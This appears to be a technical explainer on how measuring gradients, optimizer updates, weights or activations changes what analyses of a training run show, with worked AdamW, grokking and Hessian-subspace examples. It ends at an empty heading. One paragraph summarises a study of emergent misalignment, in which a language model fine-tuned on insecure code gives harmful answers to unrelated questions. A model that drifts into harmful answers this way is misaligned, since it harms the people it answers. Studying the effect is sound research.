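# Gradients, parameter updates, weights and activations: how the choice of what to measure changes what a training run appears to show

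## What can be recorded during training

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them in many small steps to bring the function's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. A research model may have tens of thousands of parameters and a large language model has billions, so nobody can follow each one through training. Researchers who want to know what a network learned, and when, usually record one quantity during training and look for the few directions along which it varies most.

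The measurement object is the quantity researchers choose to measure in a training run. Five are common: the gradient, the update, the displacement, the weights and the activations. All five can be recorded from the same run, but analyzing one often picks out different directions than analyzing another.

### One training step

This invented example uses a network with only two weights and an input of 2. The first weight, $w = 0.5$, multiplies the input to give 1. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero, leaves the 1 unchanged. This intermediate value is an activation. The second weight, $v = 3$, multiplies the activation to give an output of 3. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. If the right answer is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is $\tfrac12(3-1)^2 = 2$.

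The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, at one setting of the parameters. The error is 2, so the slope for $v$ is error times activation, $2 \times 1 = 2$, and the slope for $w$ is error times $v$ times input, $2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$. A small increase in $w$ would raise the loss about six times as much as the same increase in $v$. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest, gradient descent, subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiplier of 0.01, the update to $(w, v)$ is $(-0.12, -0.02)$, which gives new weights of $(0.38, 2.98)$. The same input now produces an activation of 0.76, an output of 2.26 and a loss of 0.80.

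At the new weights, the gradient changes to $(7.54, 0.96)$, and the second update is $(-0.075, -0.010)$. The displacement after two steps is the sum of both updates, $(-0.195, -0.030)$, so unlike a single gradient, it reflects the slopes at two different sets of weights.

Real networks follow the same steps with matrices. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, write out about the smallest network that does anything interesting:

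$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad f(x) = V h(x).$$

Here $h(x)$ denotes the activations and $f(x)$ gives one score for each possible answer. The network's output is the answer with the highest score. The loss is the cross-entropy, $\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)} - f_y(x)$, averaged over the training examples, where $y$ is the right answer. It falls as the right answer's score rises relative to the others, so a network can classify every example correctly and still have a loss well above zero.

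In the main small experiment, $W$ has 512 rows and 62 columns and $V$ has 31 rows and 512 columns, for a total of $31{,}744 + 15{,}872 = 47{,}616$ weights. The gradient, the update and the displacement are each a list of 47,616 numbers, while the hidden activations for one input are a list of 512 numbers. A researcher can measure the angle between a gradient and an update directly, but comparing either with an activation direction takes an extra step because the activation direction is in a different space.

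Real training runs also differ from the toy example in how they compute the gradient and the update. Most compute the gradient on a batch, a small sample of the examples, so its value depends on which examples are in the batch. Most transformers (the network design behind current language models) train with AdamW, a common optimizer that combines momentum, per-parameter rescaling and weight decay, so the update is no longer a multiple of the gradient. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan use a different optimizer. It takes a step of the same length for any nonzero gradient, so the gradient's length can't be inferred from the step's length. It then shrinks the weights slightly.

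### What a checkpoint preserves

Training projects usually save a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken at intervals, rather than everything that could be recorded. Gradients, parameter updates, weights and activations differ in how well a researcher can recover them from these checkpoints.

| Measurement object | What it is | How to obtain it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters at one moment | Read them from the checkpoint |
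| Displacement | The total change in the parameters since the start of training, or since a stated checkpoint | Subtract the starting checkpoint from a later one |
| Update | The change the optimizer makes to the parameters, in one step or between two checkpoints | Subtract neighbouring checkpoints; single steps need a checkpoint at every step, or a log |
| Gradient | The slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, at one setting of the parameters | Recompute it from a checkpoint and a batch; the gradient used in training needs the original batch, or a log |
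| Activations | The values the network computes inside itself for an input | Run the checkpoint on chosen inputs |

An "update" can cover one training step or many. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) defines it as the change over a single step, $\delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) instead uses the difference between checkpoints 25 steps apart, or 200 in the experiments with several tasks. That difference is a sum of many steps, in which back-and-forth motion has already cancelled. The spacing can affect the result. When *Mode Dynamics* (2026), a paper on training trajectories, narrowed the gap between checkpoints in a small model from 1,000 steps to 100, the average count of leading modes rose only from 2.0 to 3.0, but the subspaces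 they span shifted.

Recomputed gradients also depend on which data is used. Xu computes them on one fixed batch of 512 examples, which makes them comparable across checkpoints, but they are not the gradients used to update the weights during training. Recovering those requires the original data order. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each and a tool that reconstructs the batch at every training step, so anyone can recompute the training gradient at a Pythia checkpoint. For most of the run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and recovering the gradients between them requires rerunning the training because the weights at those steps are missing.

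The alternative is to log more during training. Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025), in *Pico*, built a training library that saves activations and gradients at chosen intervals, along with the batch that produced them. They warn that frequent logging can significantly increase the storage and computation required.

Wang and Du (2026), in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied one analysis to logged gradients from the Pico models and to 153 checkpoint differences from Pythia. They found distinct patterns in the two families and declined to treat the two sets of numbers as interchangeable. That caution is right, but the comparison is limited because the model family and the quantity measured change together, so either could explain some of the contrast. Recomputing gradients at the Pythia checkpoints would help to separate their effects.

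### Projections and principal components

If a network has three parameters, each setting of them is a point in three-dimensional space, and training traces a path through that space. An update is a short arrow from one point on the path to the next, and the displacement is the straight arrow from the starting point to the current one. The gradient is an arrow pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

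The projection of an arrow onto a direction is the length of its shadow on a line in that direction, with a minus sign if the shadow points backwards. If the direction $v$ has length 1, the projection of $x$ is $\langle x, v\rangle = \sum_i x_i v_i$. Dividing this by the length of $x$ gives the cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The first gradient and first update of the two-weight network have a cosine similarity of −1, because gradient descent moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. The network's first and second gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.999.

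Suppose many recorded arrows all start from one point, and their tips form a cloud shaped like a surfboard, centred on that point. Singular value decomposition first finds the direction along which the squared projections have the largest sum, which here is the length of the board. It then finds the best direction perpendicular to the first, across the board's width, and finally the one through its thickness. These directions are the principal components, and each captures as much as possible of the variation left by those before it. If the recorded vectors are the rows of a matrix $X$, the directions are its right singular vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and the squared singular value $\sigma_k^2$ is the sum of squared projections onto $v_k$. Component $k$ accounts for a share $\sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ of the total.

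When a run's checkpoints lie far from the origin compared with their spread, the result of principal component analysis (PCA) depends on whether the analyst first subtracts their average position. With that subtraction, which is standard, the first component follows the direction in which the checkpoints vary most. Without it, the first component points from the origin towards the checkpoints, however they are spread. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, does not subtract the average because the paper aims to find the steady drift away from the starting weights. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) measured each checkpoint from the final weights and found between 40% and 90% of the variation in two dimensions. Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the reference point.

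PCA is feasible even for large modern networks. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* shows the standard method, which needs only the $T \times T$ matrix of inner products between $T$ recorded vectors. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the much larger parameter covariance matrix. Twenty vectors can therefore reveal at most 20 directions, however many parameters the network has. The ICLR blog post *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, however, advises against running PCA on weights because they are typically too high-dimensional, and runs it on the losses of individual examples, which are another quantity that can be recorded.

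A basis is any set of directions onto which one projects a measurement object. Xu's papers repeatedly use the leading update directions, which are the top singular vectors of a sliding window of updates, and call them the spectral edge. The *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity* paper uses windows of 20 updates and keeps three directions.

### The cosine between two random directions

With millions of parameters, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular, whereas in a three-dimensional room they often point roughly the same way or roughly opposite ways. In three dimensions, every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely, and the average absolute value is 0.5. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) gives the exact density of the angle $\theta$ between two random directions in $D$ dimensions, which is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{D-2}$. For large $D$, that power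 is practically zero except close to 90 degrees.

The typical size of a cosine that arises by chance takes a few lines to work out. The calculation is original, but its first step, a rotation, also appears in a biology paper, *Detecting (non)parallel evolution in multidimensional spaces*.

1. Rotate the axes so that the first direction is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second direction, $u_1$.
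2. That direction has length 1, so $u_1^2 + \dots + u_D^2 = 1$. No coordinate is special, so the average of $u_1^2$ is $1/D$, and the typical spread of $u_1$ is $1/\sqrt{D}$.
3. For large $D$ the coordinate follows a bell curve almost exactly, and the average size of a bell-curve variable, ignoring sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ times its spread.

The typical cosine is therefore about $0.8/\sqrt{D}$. One block of the transformer in Xu's drift paper has about 3.1 million parameters, so the typical cosine for that block is about $0.8/\sqrt{3{,}100{,}000} \approx 0.00045$.

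A cosine of 0.15 in this block is more than 300 times the chance level, although it would be unremarkable in three dimensions. Xu's paper is inconsistent about the chance level. One plot puts it at about 0.0004, in line with the formula, while the text elsewhere uses 0.01, which would fit a space of only $(0.8/0.01)^2 = 6{,}400$ dimensions. The formula assumes that at least one of the two directions is uniformly random over all $D$ parameters. If both vectors have nearly all their length in the same few thousand parameters, chance alone produces much larger cosines.

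### Modular addition and grokking

Several of the experiments that compare different things to measure use the same small task, addition modulo 97. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are $97^2 = 9{,}409$ possible questions and 97 possible answers. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The experimenter trains the network on some of the questions and tests it on the rest.

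Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that small transformers on such tasks can reach near-perfect accuracy on the training questions while still failing on unseen ones, then learn to answer those much later. They called this delayed shift from memorising to generalising grokking. In their best-known example, modular division, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen questions took close to a million steps to reach that level. They switched off weight decay for that run to lengthen the delay. In most of their experiments, they used AdamW with strong weight decay, and the models generalised sooner.

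How the questions are divided between training and testing can strongly affect the results. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, reproduced grokking on addition modulo 97 with a random half of the questions for training. When they kept each question and its mirror image, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, on the same side of the split and changed nothing else, accuracy on unseen questions stayed low in all ten repetitions. Published splits also vary widely. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20% of the questions, so its runs are not the same experiment as those of Tian and colleagues, even though both use the same task.

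Modular addition is useful to study because researchers know what a successful network computes. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The network placed each number on a circle and added by rotating, using five frequencies of rotation. The researchers found this periodic structure in both the weights and the activations. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while deleting the other 95% slightly improved it. The rotation mechanism formed gradually, before the sudden rise in test accuracy, which came only as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

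A plot of the training loss can fail to show changes in a network's activations and in its accuracy on unseen questions. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a stretch of 7,500 updates, fixed in advance, in which every training answer was already correct and the loss varied by less than 8%. During that stretch, accuracy on unseen questions rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of variation in the activations that depended only on the sum of the two numbers rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. They also fitted a new output layer to the activations, using only training questions. It reached 90% accuracy on unseen questions more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the learning would have appeared to happen earlier in the activations than in the network's answers.

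The same can happen with directions. Suppose one person analyses a grokking run's updates and another analyses its gradients. Their leading directions may be nearly perpendicular even if both computed correctly. The first has found the directions in which the parameters moved most during the window, and the second has found the directions in which the loss on a particular batch was steepest. Neither has yet shown that the network learned to add along those directions.

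## Why a gradient and an update point in different directions

Under pure gradient descent, a single update is parallel to the gradient that produced it. Xu writes that analyses of updates and of gradients agree only in this case. Even then, an update measured between checkpoints 25 steps apart combines gradients from 25 different sets of weights, and usually from different batches, so it may not be parallel to the gradient at either checkpoint.

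AdamW turns the update away from the gradient within a single step.

### The parts of an AdamW step

AdamW builds on an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and another of the squared gradient, $s$:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad s_t = \beta_2 s_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 .$$

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat s_t$. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, added weight decay as a separate term. In the form now in common use, the AdamW update is

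$$\delta_t = -\eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat s_t}+\varepsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_t\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The squaring, square root and division all happen separately for each parameter.

The average $\hat m_t$ is the momentum. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the newest gradient makes up 10% of the average in the long run, and the ten newest make up 65%, since $1-0.9^{10} = 0.65$. Zeiler (2012), in *ADADELTA*, explains the benefit of averaging with the example of a long, narrow valley. The slopes across the valley are steep but keep changing sign as the weights bounce from side to side, so they mostly cancel in the average. The gentle slopes along the valley floor keep the same sign and add up.

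For example, suppose the slope across the valley alternates between 1 and −1, while the slope along it is always 0.1. Every gradient then lies 5.7 degrees from the line across the valley. After many steps, averaging shrinks the alternating part to $(1-0.9)/(1+0.9) = 0.053$ and leaves the steady part at 0.1, so the momentum lies 62 degrees from that line.

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat s_t}$ then rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. That size is 1 across the valley and 0.1 along it, so $(0.053, 0.1)$ becomes $(0.053, 1)$. This step is 87 degrees from the line across the valley, and almost perpendicular to the gradients that produced it. Xu's paper on drift describes the same two effects in transformer training: momentum filters out fast fluctuations, and the rescaling shrinks the updates to parameters whose gradients vary widely but average close to zero.

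Kingma and Ba point out that multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the rescaled step unchanged, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A parameter with a steady slope of 0.01 therefore moves as far as one with a steady slope of 1. On the first step of training, $\hat m$ is the gradient itself and $\sqrt{\hat s}$ is its absolute value, so every parameter with a nonzero slope moves by almost exactly the learning rate, up if its slope is negative and down if its slope is positive.

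How much this first step differs in direction from the gradient depends on how unequal the slopes are. For $D$ parameters, the cosine between the gradient and its vector of signs is

$$\frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{D}\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

If all the slopes have the same size, the cosine is 1. If one slope is much larger than all the others combined, the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.001 for a million parameters.

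Weight decay, the term $\lambda\theta_t$, doesn't depend on the loss. It multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, a factor that *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) writes as $\kappa$. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, it shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step.

The same decay setting can shrink weights by very different amounts in different software. Loshchilov and Hutter's published algorithm doesn't multiply the decay by the learning rate, so a decay of 1 would erase every weight in one step. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* multiplies the two, and the formula above follows PyTorch.

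### A two-parameter example

Take a model with two parameters, currently at $(0, 5)$, and a gradient that stays at $(1, 0.01)$. The example is original, but its learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 1 match the settings in Xu's modular arithmetic experiments. Because the gradient is steady, averaging it changes nothing, and momentum plays no part. Leaving out the tiny $\varepsilon$, the calculation is:

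$$\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat s}} = \left(\frac{1}{1}, \frac{0.01}{0.01}\right) = (1, 1), \qquad \lambda\theta = 1 \times (0, 5) = (0, 5),$$

$$\delta = -0.001 \times \big[(1,1) + (0,5)\big] = (-0.001, -0.006).$$

| Quantity | Value | Angle from the first axis, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(1, 0.01)$ | 0.6° |
| Scaled step, without decay | $(-0.001, -0.001)$ | 45° |
| Full update | $(-0.001, -0.006)$ | 81° |

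One training step has three different main directions. The gradient has 99.99% of its squared length in the first parameter, so someone who analysed it would conclude that almost everything was happening there. The update has 97% of its squared length ($36/37$) in the second parameter.

Both would be right about the quantity they measured, but the update's longest component is not the one that lowers the loss most. For a small step, the change in the loss is approximately the sum of each slope times the corresponding movement:

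$$1 \times (-0.001) + 0.01 \times (-0.006) = -0.00106.$$

The first parameter accounts for 94% of that reduction. Most of the second parameter's movement comes from weight decay, which would pull it towards zero just as strongly if its slope were zero.

Weight decay can even move a weight in the direction that increases the loss. If the first parameter were −5 instead of 0, decay would add 0.005 to it while the scaled gradient subtracted 0.001. The update would be $(0.004, -0.006)$, and the loss would rise by about 0.0039.

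The position of the decay term in the formula also matters. Before AdamW, common software added $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient at the start of the step, a method called L2 regularization. Loshchilov and Hutter show that plain gradient descent gives the same result either way if the strengths match, but Adam doesn't. In the two-parameter example, the combined gradient would be $(1, 5.01)$. If it stayed constant, Adam would rescale it to $(1, 1)$, and the update would be $(-0.001, -0.001)$, as if there were no decay.

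### Units and the inner product

The gradient's direction depends on the units of the parameters. A road that climbs 1 centimetre per metre climbs 1,000 centimetres per kilometre. Likewise, measuring a parameter in units ten times larger makes its slope ten times larger. Suppose the slopes for two parameters are 1 and 0.01, so the gradient points 0.6 degrees from the first axis. Measuring the second parameter in units 100 times larger raises its slope to 1 and moves the gradient to 45 degrees from that axis, even though the model and its loss haven't changed.

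Weights have no physical units, but those in a ReLU network can be rescaled in a similar way. The two-weight network described earlier has $w = 0.5$ and $v = 3$, and turns an input of 2 into an output of 3. Changing the weights to $w = 5$ and $v = 0.3$ leaves the output the same for every input, but changes the slopes for $(w, v)$ from $(12, 2)$ to $(1.2, 20)$, so $v$ now has the larger slope. With a multiplier of 0.01, one step of gradient descent reduces the loss from 2 to 0.80 with the original weights and to almost zero with the new ones.

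Zeiler noticed that plain gradient descent mixes units. If the loss is a pure number, the gradient has the inverse of the parameter's units, but gradient descent adds a multiple of it to the parameter. Adam has a related problem. It divides the gradient by the size of recent gradients, which leaves a pure number. AdamW then adds a decay term in the parameter's own units, so the share of decay in an update also depends on the units.

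*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) describes the difference mathematically. An update is a vector, a displacement from one point in parameter space to another. The list of slopes is a covector, a rule that takes any small displacement and returns the change in the loss. The paper calls this list the differential and keeps the word "gradient" for a vector made from it. When the coordinates change, a vector $x$ becomes $Jx$ and a covector $\omega$ becomes $J^{-\top}\omega$, where $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the new coordinates change with the old ones.

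A change of units multiplies or divides each component of the update and the gradient by a constant. If the second parameter is measured in units 100 times larger, the update changes from $(-0.001, -0.006)$ to $(-0.001, -0.00006)$ and the gradient changes from $(1, 0.01)$ to $(1, 1)$. The predicted change in the loss is still $-0.001 - 0.00006 = -0.00106$. But the cosine between the gradient and the update goes from −0.17 to −0.75, because it is the predicted change divided by the lengths of the two vectors, and both lengths depend on the units.

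Lengths and angles therefore require a choice of inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The general form is $\langle x, y\rangle_G = x^\top G\, y$. The usual formula sets $G$ to the identity matrix, which gives every parameter equal weight. To keep the original lengths in the new units, $G$ would have to be a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10,000. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that results seem to depend on the parametrisation because researchers leave $G$ out of their formulas and then forget to convert it. They recommend writing it down even when it's the identity.

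Principal components depend on the choice of units too. Updates close to $(-0.001, -0.006)$ have a first component near the second axis, but in the larger units their first component is about 3 degrees from the first axis. Random baselines also depend on the units, because directions that are uniformly random in one set of units favour some parameters in another.

The steepest direction also depends on how the size of a step is measured. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) argues that an optimizer should always use an explicit map, based on a chosen measure of step size, to convert the gradient into an update. If step size means ordinary length, the best step lies along the gradient, as in gradient descent. If it means the largest change in any single parameter, the best step depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries, as in Adam's first step. For the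 gradient $(1, 0.01)$, the first step lies at 0.6 degrees to the first parameter's axis and the second at 45 degrees.

This is a reason to doubt that the gradient is a clean signal and the update a distorted copy of it. The slopes don't depend on the optimizer's momentum or decay, but treating them as a direction assumes that a change of one unit means the same thing for every parameter. That assumption does little harm when a researcher compares two quantities from one run in fixed coordinates, but it matters more when the researcher compares networks with different parametrisations or claims to have found the direction that is important for the loss.

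For some questions, researchers can avoid the problem by multiplying a gradient by an update. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this method in a 14-billion-parameter language model to study why training on insecure code can lead to harmful answers to unrelated questions. The update was Adam's first step, the negative signs of the training gradient. The gradient was taken from a score for how much the model prefers harmful answers to harmless ones. Their product predicts how quickly the first step would raise the score. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, it was higher for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material. The answers the models wrote after 375 training steps did not differ in this way, so the prediction captured a small shift in probabilities rather than a visible change in behaviour.

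### Adding up the gradients of several tasks

A network that learns several tasks at once usually minimises the sum of their losses. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so where two tasks push a parameter in opposite directions, their gradients cancel.

Suppose tasks A and B have the gradients

$$g_A = (10, 1), \qquad g_B = (-10, 1), \qquad g_A + g_B = (0, 2).$$

Each task is ten times as sensitive to the first parameter as to the second, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 gives an update of $(0, -0.002)$, which does not change the first parameter. Principal components of such updates would lie entirely along the second axis. The same method applied to the two task gradients puts 99% of their squared length along the first axis, where the squared projections add up to $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$, compared with $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ along the second.

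Xu lists this cancellation, along with momentum, scaling and decay, as a reason updates can miss the directions that matter to a task. Xu describes the combined direction in a transformer trained on four kinds of modular arithmetic as generically orthogonal to the directions that matter to any one of the four tasks.

For gradients, a short original calculation shows that this requires strong conflict between the tasks. Write $g$ for the total of the task gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$. Then

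$$\langle g_1, g\rangle + \dots + \langle g_n, g\rangle = \langle g, g\rangle = \lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

If the total isn't zero, the right side is positive, so the total can't be perpendicular to every task gradient. It can be nearly perpendicular to all of them only if it is much shorter than they are, as in the two-task example, where its length is 2 and theirs are about 10. Four gradients of equal length, all perpendicular to one another, have a total with a cosine of 0.5 to each. Comparing the total's length with the lengths of the task gradients is therefore a quick way to test how much the gradients cancel. This test doesn't settle Xu's case, which concerns AdamW updates, because the optimizer can further change the update's direction after the gradients are added.

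AdamW can also enlarge the update to a parameter when the tasks' gradients for it nearly cancel. If the two tasks' slopes for the first parameter were 10 and −9.99, the total gradient would be $(0.01, 2)$. If that total stayed steady, the scaled step would be $(-0.001, -0.001)$, which moves both parameters equally. AdamW would magnify the small amount left after the slopes cancel, but it would still move the first parameter in the direction that hurts task B.

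A researcher can't recover the separate task gradients from the updates, because many different pairs have the same total. The conflicting gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(-10, 1)$ add up to $(0, 2)$, and so do two identical gradients of $(0, 1)$. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to return to a checkpoint and compute the gradient of each task's loss separately.

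## Gradients that align with sharp curvature without reducing the loss

Even under plain gradient descent, where each update is parallel to the gradient, most of the gradient can lie in directions where training makes no lasting progress. This happens because the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than in others.

### The Hessian and the dominant subspace

The Hessian $H$ is a matrix that describes how the slopes in the gradient change as the parameters move. It has one row and one column per parameter, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ changes. A small movement $\delta$ changes the gradient from $g$ to about $g + H\delta$.

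Moving along an eigenvector of the Hessian changes the gradient only along that direction, and the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The loss rises steeply on both sides when the eigenvalue is large, as in a narrow valley, and the slope hardly changes when it is near zero. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

The dominant subspace is spanned by the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply, which are the $k$ eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues. The remaining directions form the bulk subspace. The matrix $P = \sum_{i=1}^k u_i u_i^\top$ splits any gradient $g$ into two perpendicular parts, a dominant component $Pg$ and a bulk component $g - Pg$. The Hessian of a network with 90,000 parameters has about 8 billion entries, but researchers don't need to store it. Standard software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without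 building it, and repeating that product is enough to find the top eigenvectors.

### The 2018 observation

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches. At each point they computed the gradient and the Hessian on the whole training set, set $k$ to the number of classes, and measured the fraction

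$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\lVert Pg\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction began small and soon rose close to 1 in a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), and in a convolutional network and the larger ResNet-18 trained on small photographs (CIFAR10). Both datasets have ten classes. The fully connected network has about 90,000 parameters, so a random direction would have only about $10/90{,}000$, or 0.01%, of its squared length in the dominant subspace.

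The subspace also changed slowly. The top ten directions after about a hundred steps overlapped substantially with the top ten much later in training, while the next ten soon drifted away.

From these two findings, Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the loss by about $-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$. If nearly all of $\lVert g\rVert^2$ comes from the dominant component, a step along that component alone should reduce the loss by nearly as much as the full step.

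Their control experiments indicate that a concentrated gradient doesn't show that a network is learning anything general. When they relabelled the digits as odd or even, the number of large eigenvalues fell from ten to two, so the size of the subspace depends on the labels. But when they shuffled the labels at random, so that the network could only memorise, ten large eigenvalues remained. The cosine between $g$ and $Hg$, their easily computed stand-in for $f_{\text{top}}$, was still 0.86, compared with 0.96 or 0.97 for the same network on the real labels.

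They did not train with the dominant component alone. They noted that doing so might change the curvature or make the subspace move, and left the experiment for later work.

### Training with one component removed

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) ran that experiment in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They measured alignment as $\chi_k = \lVert Pg\rVert / \lVert g\rVert$, the square root of the 2018 fraction, so an alignment of 0.95 means that 90% of the gradient's squared length is in the dominant subspace. They trained three small networks with batches of 50 examples, a constant learning rate and a squared-error loss.

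| Network | Training data | $k$ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers of width 200 | 5,000 handwritten digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers of width 32 | 5,000 small photographs | 10 | 0.001 |
| Transformer, 2 layers of width 64 | 1,000 film-review sentences, positive or negative | 2 | 0.001 |

Each run began with ordinary SGD. Once a running average of the alignment passed 0.95, the experimenters switched to one of two rules, where $g_t$ is the gradient on the current batch:

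$$\text{Dom-SGD: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta P g_t, \qquad \text{Bulk-SGD: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta (I-P) g_t .$$

They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step of Dom-SGD, so an outdated estimate of the steep directions can't explain the result.

With Dom-SGD, the training loss stopped falling in all three networks and slowly rose over the long run. With Bulk-SGD, the loss fell about as well as with ordinary SGD, even though Bulk-SGD discarded most of every update. The weights stayed near the switching point under Dom-SGD but moved about as far under Bulk-SGD as under SGD. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when the convolutional network had reached about 53% training accuracy and the transformer about 69%.

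Dom-SGD also failed with the cross-entropy loss and in two standard image networks, VGG11 and ResNet8. Song and colleagues report results for Bulk-SGD in fewer settings. In their only test of generalisation, on the full set of digits, Bulk-SGD matched SGD's accuracy on unseen images.

They then replaced SGD with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. With the same starting weights and small learning rates, the alignment stayed near 0 instead of near 1. Yet in the fully connected network, where they compared the two training paths, the distance between the paths was much smaller than the distance either had travelled. Switching from SGD to full-batch descent halfway through a run made the alignment collapse almost at once, and the reverse switch restored it.

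The contrast comes from a small difference in the weights. Noisy measurements don't explain it, because both gradients were measured on the full training set.

### A valley with two parameters

Song and colleagues reproduce the effect with the loss

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12\left(1000x^2 + y^2\right).$$

This loss is a long valley with steep sides along $x$ and a gentle floor along $y$. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1000 and 1, so the dominant subspace is the $x$-axis. Each batch adds or subtracts $100xy$ to the loss at random, and this noise averages to zero. The slope on a batch is $1000x \pm 100y$ along $x$ and $y \pm 100x$ along $y$.

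With their learning rate of 0.0001, a step changes $x$ to $x - 0.0001(1000x \pm 100y)$, which near $y = 1$ is

$$x \leftarrow 0.9x \pm 0.01 .$$

The factor 0.9 pulls $x$ towards the valley floor, and the noise keeps knocking it away. The size of the resulting jitter, and the other figures worked out for this valley below, are original calculations. If $s$ is the typical size of $x$, it settles where one step leaves the average of $x^2$ unchanged:

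$$s^2 = 0.81s^2 + 0.0001, \qquad s = \sqrt{0.0001/0.19} \approx 0.023 .$$

The $x$-slope of the full loss is then typically $1000 \times 0.023 = 23$, while the $y$-slope is 1, so the alignment is $23/\sqrt{23^2+1^2} = 0.999$. Full-batch descent has no noise, so $x$ and the alignment both shrink to zero. The two paths stay within a few hundredths of each other and advance along $y$ at the same rate.

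Starting from $y = 1$ and a typical $x$ of 0.023, the different rules give these results after 10,000 steps:

| Rule | $y$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.76 |
| SGD | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Full-batch descent | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Dominant component only | 1 | 0.76 |
| Bulk component only | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The bulk-only rule makes all the progress along $y$ but can't correct $x$, so the error in $x$ permanently adds 0.26 to the loss. Bulk-SGD had no such limitation in the real networks, so the toy loss explains Dom-SGD's failure better than Bulk-SGD's full success.

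The example also shows where the 2018 argument fails. The first-order estimate of the loss reduction per step is $0.0001 \times 23^2 = 0.053$ from movement in $x$, over 500 times the $0.0001 \times 1^2 = 0.0001$ from movement in $y$. But the noise also makes $x$ overshoot. The average squared step in $x$ is $0.01s^2 + 0.0001 = 0.000105$, which, with the curvature of 1000, increases the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 1000 \times 0.000105 = 0.053$. The decrease and increase from movement in $x$ cancel, leaving only the small decrease from movement in $y$.

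### When a step along the steep directions helps

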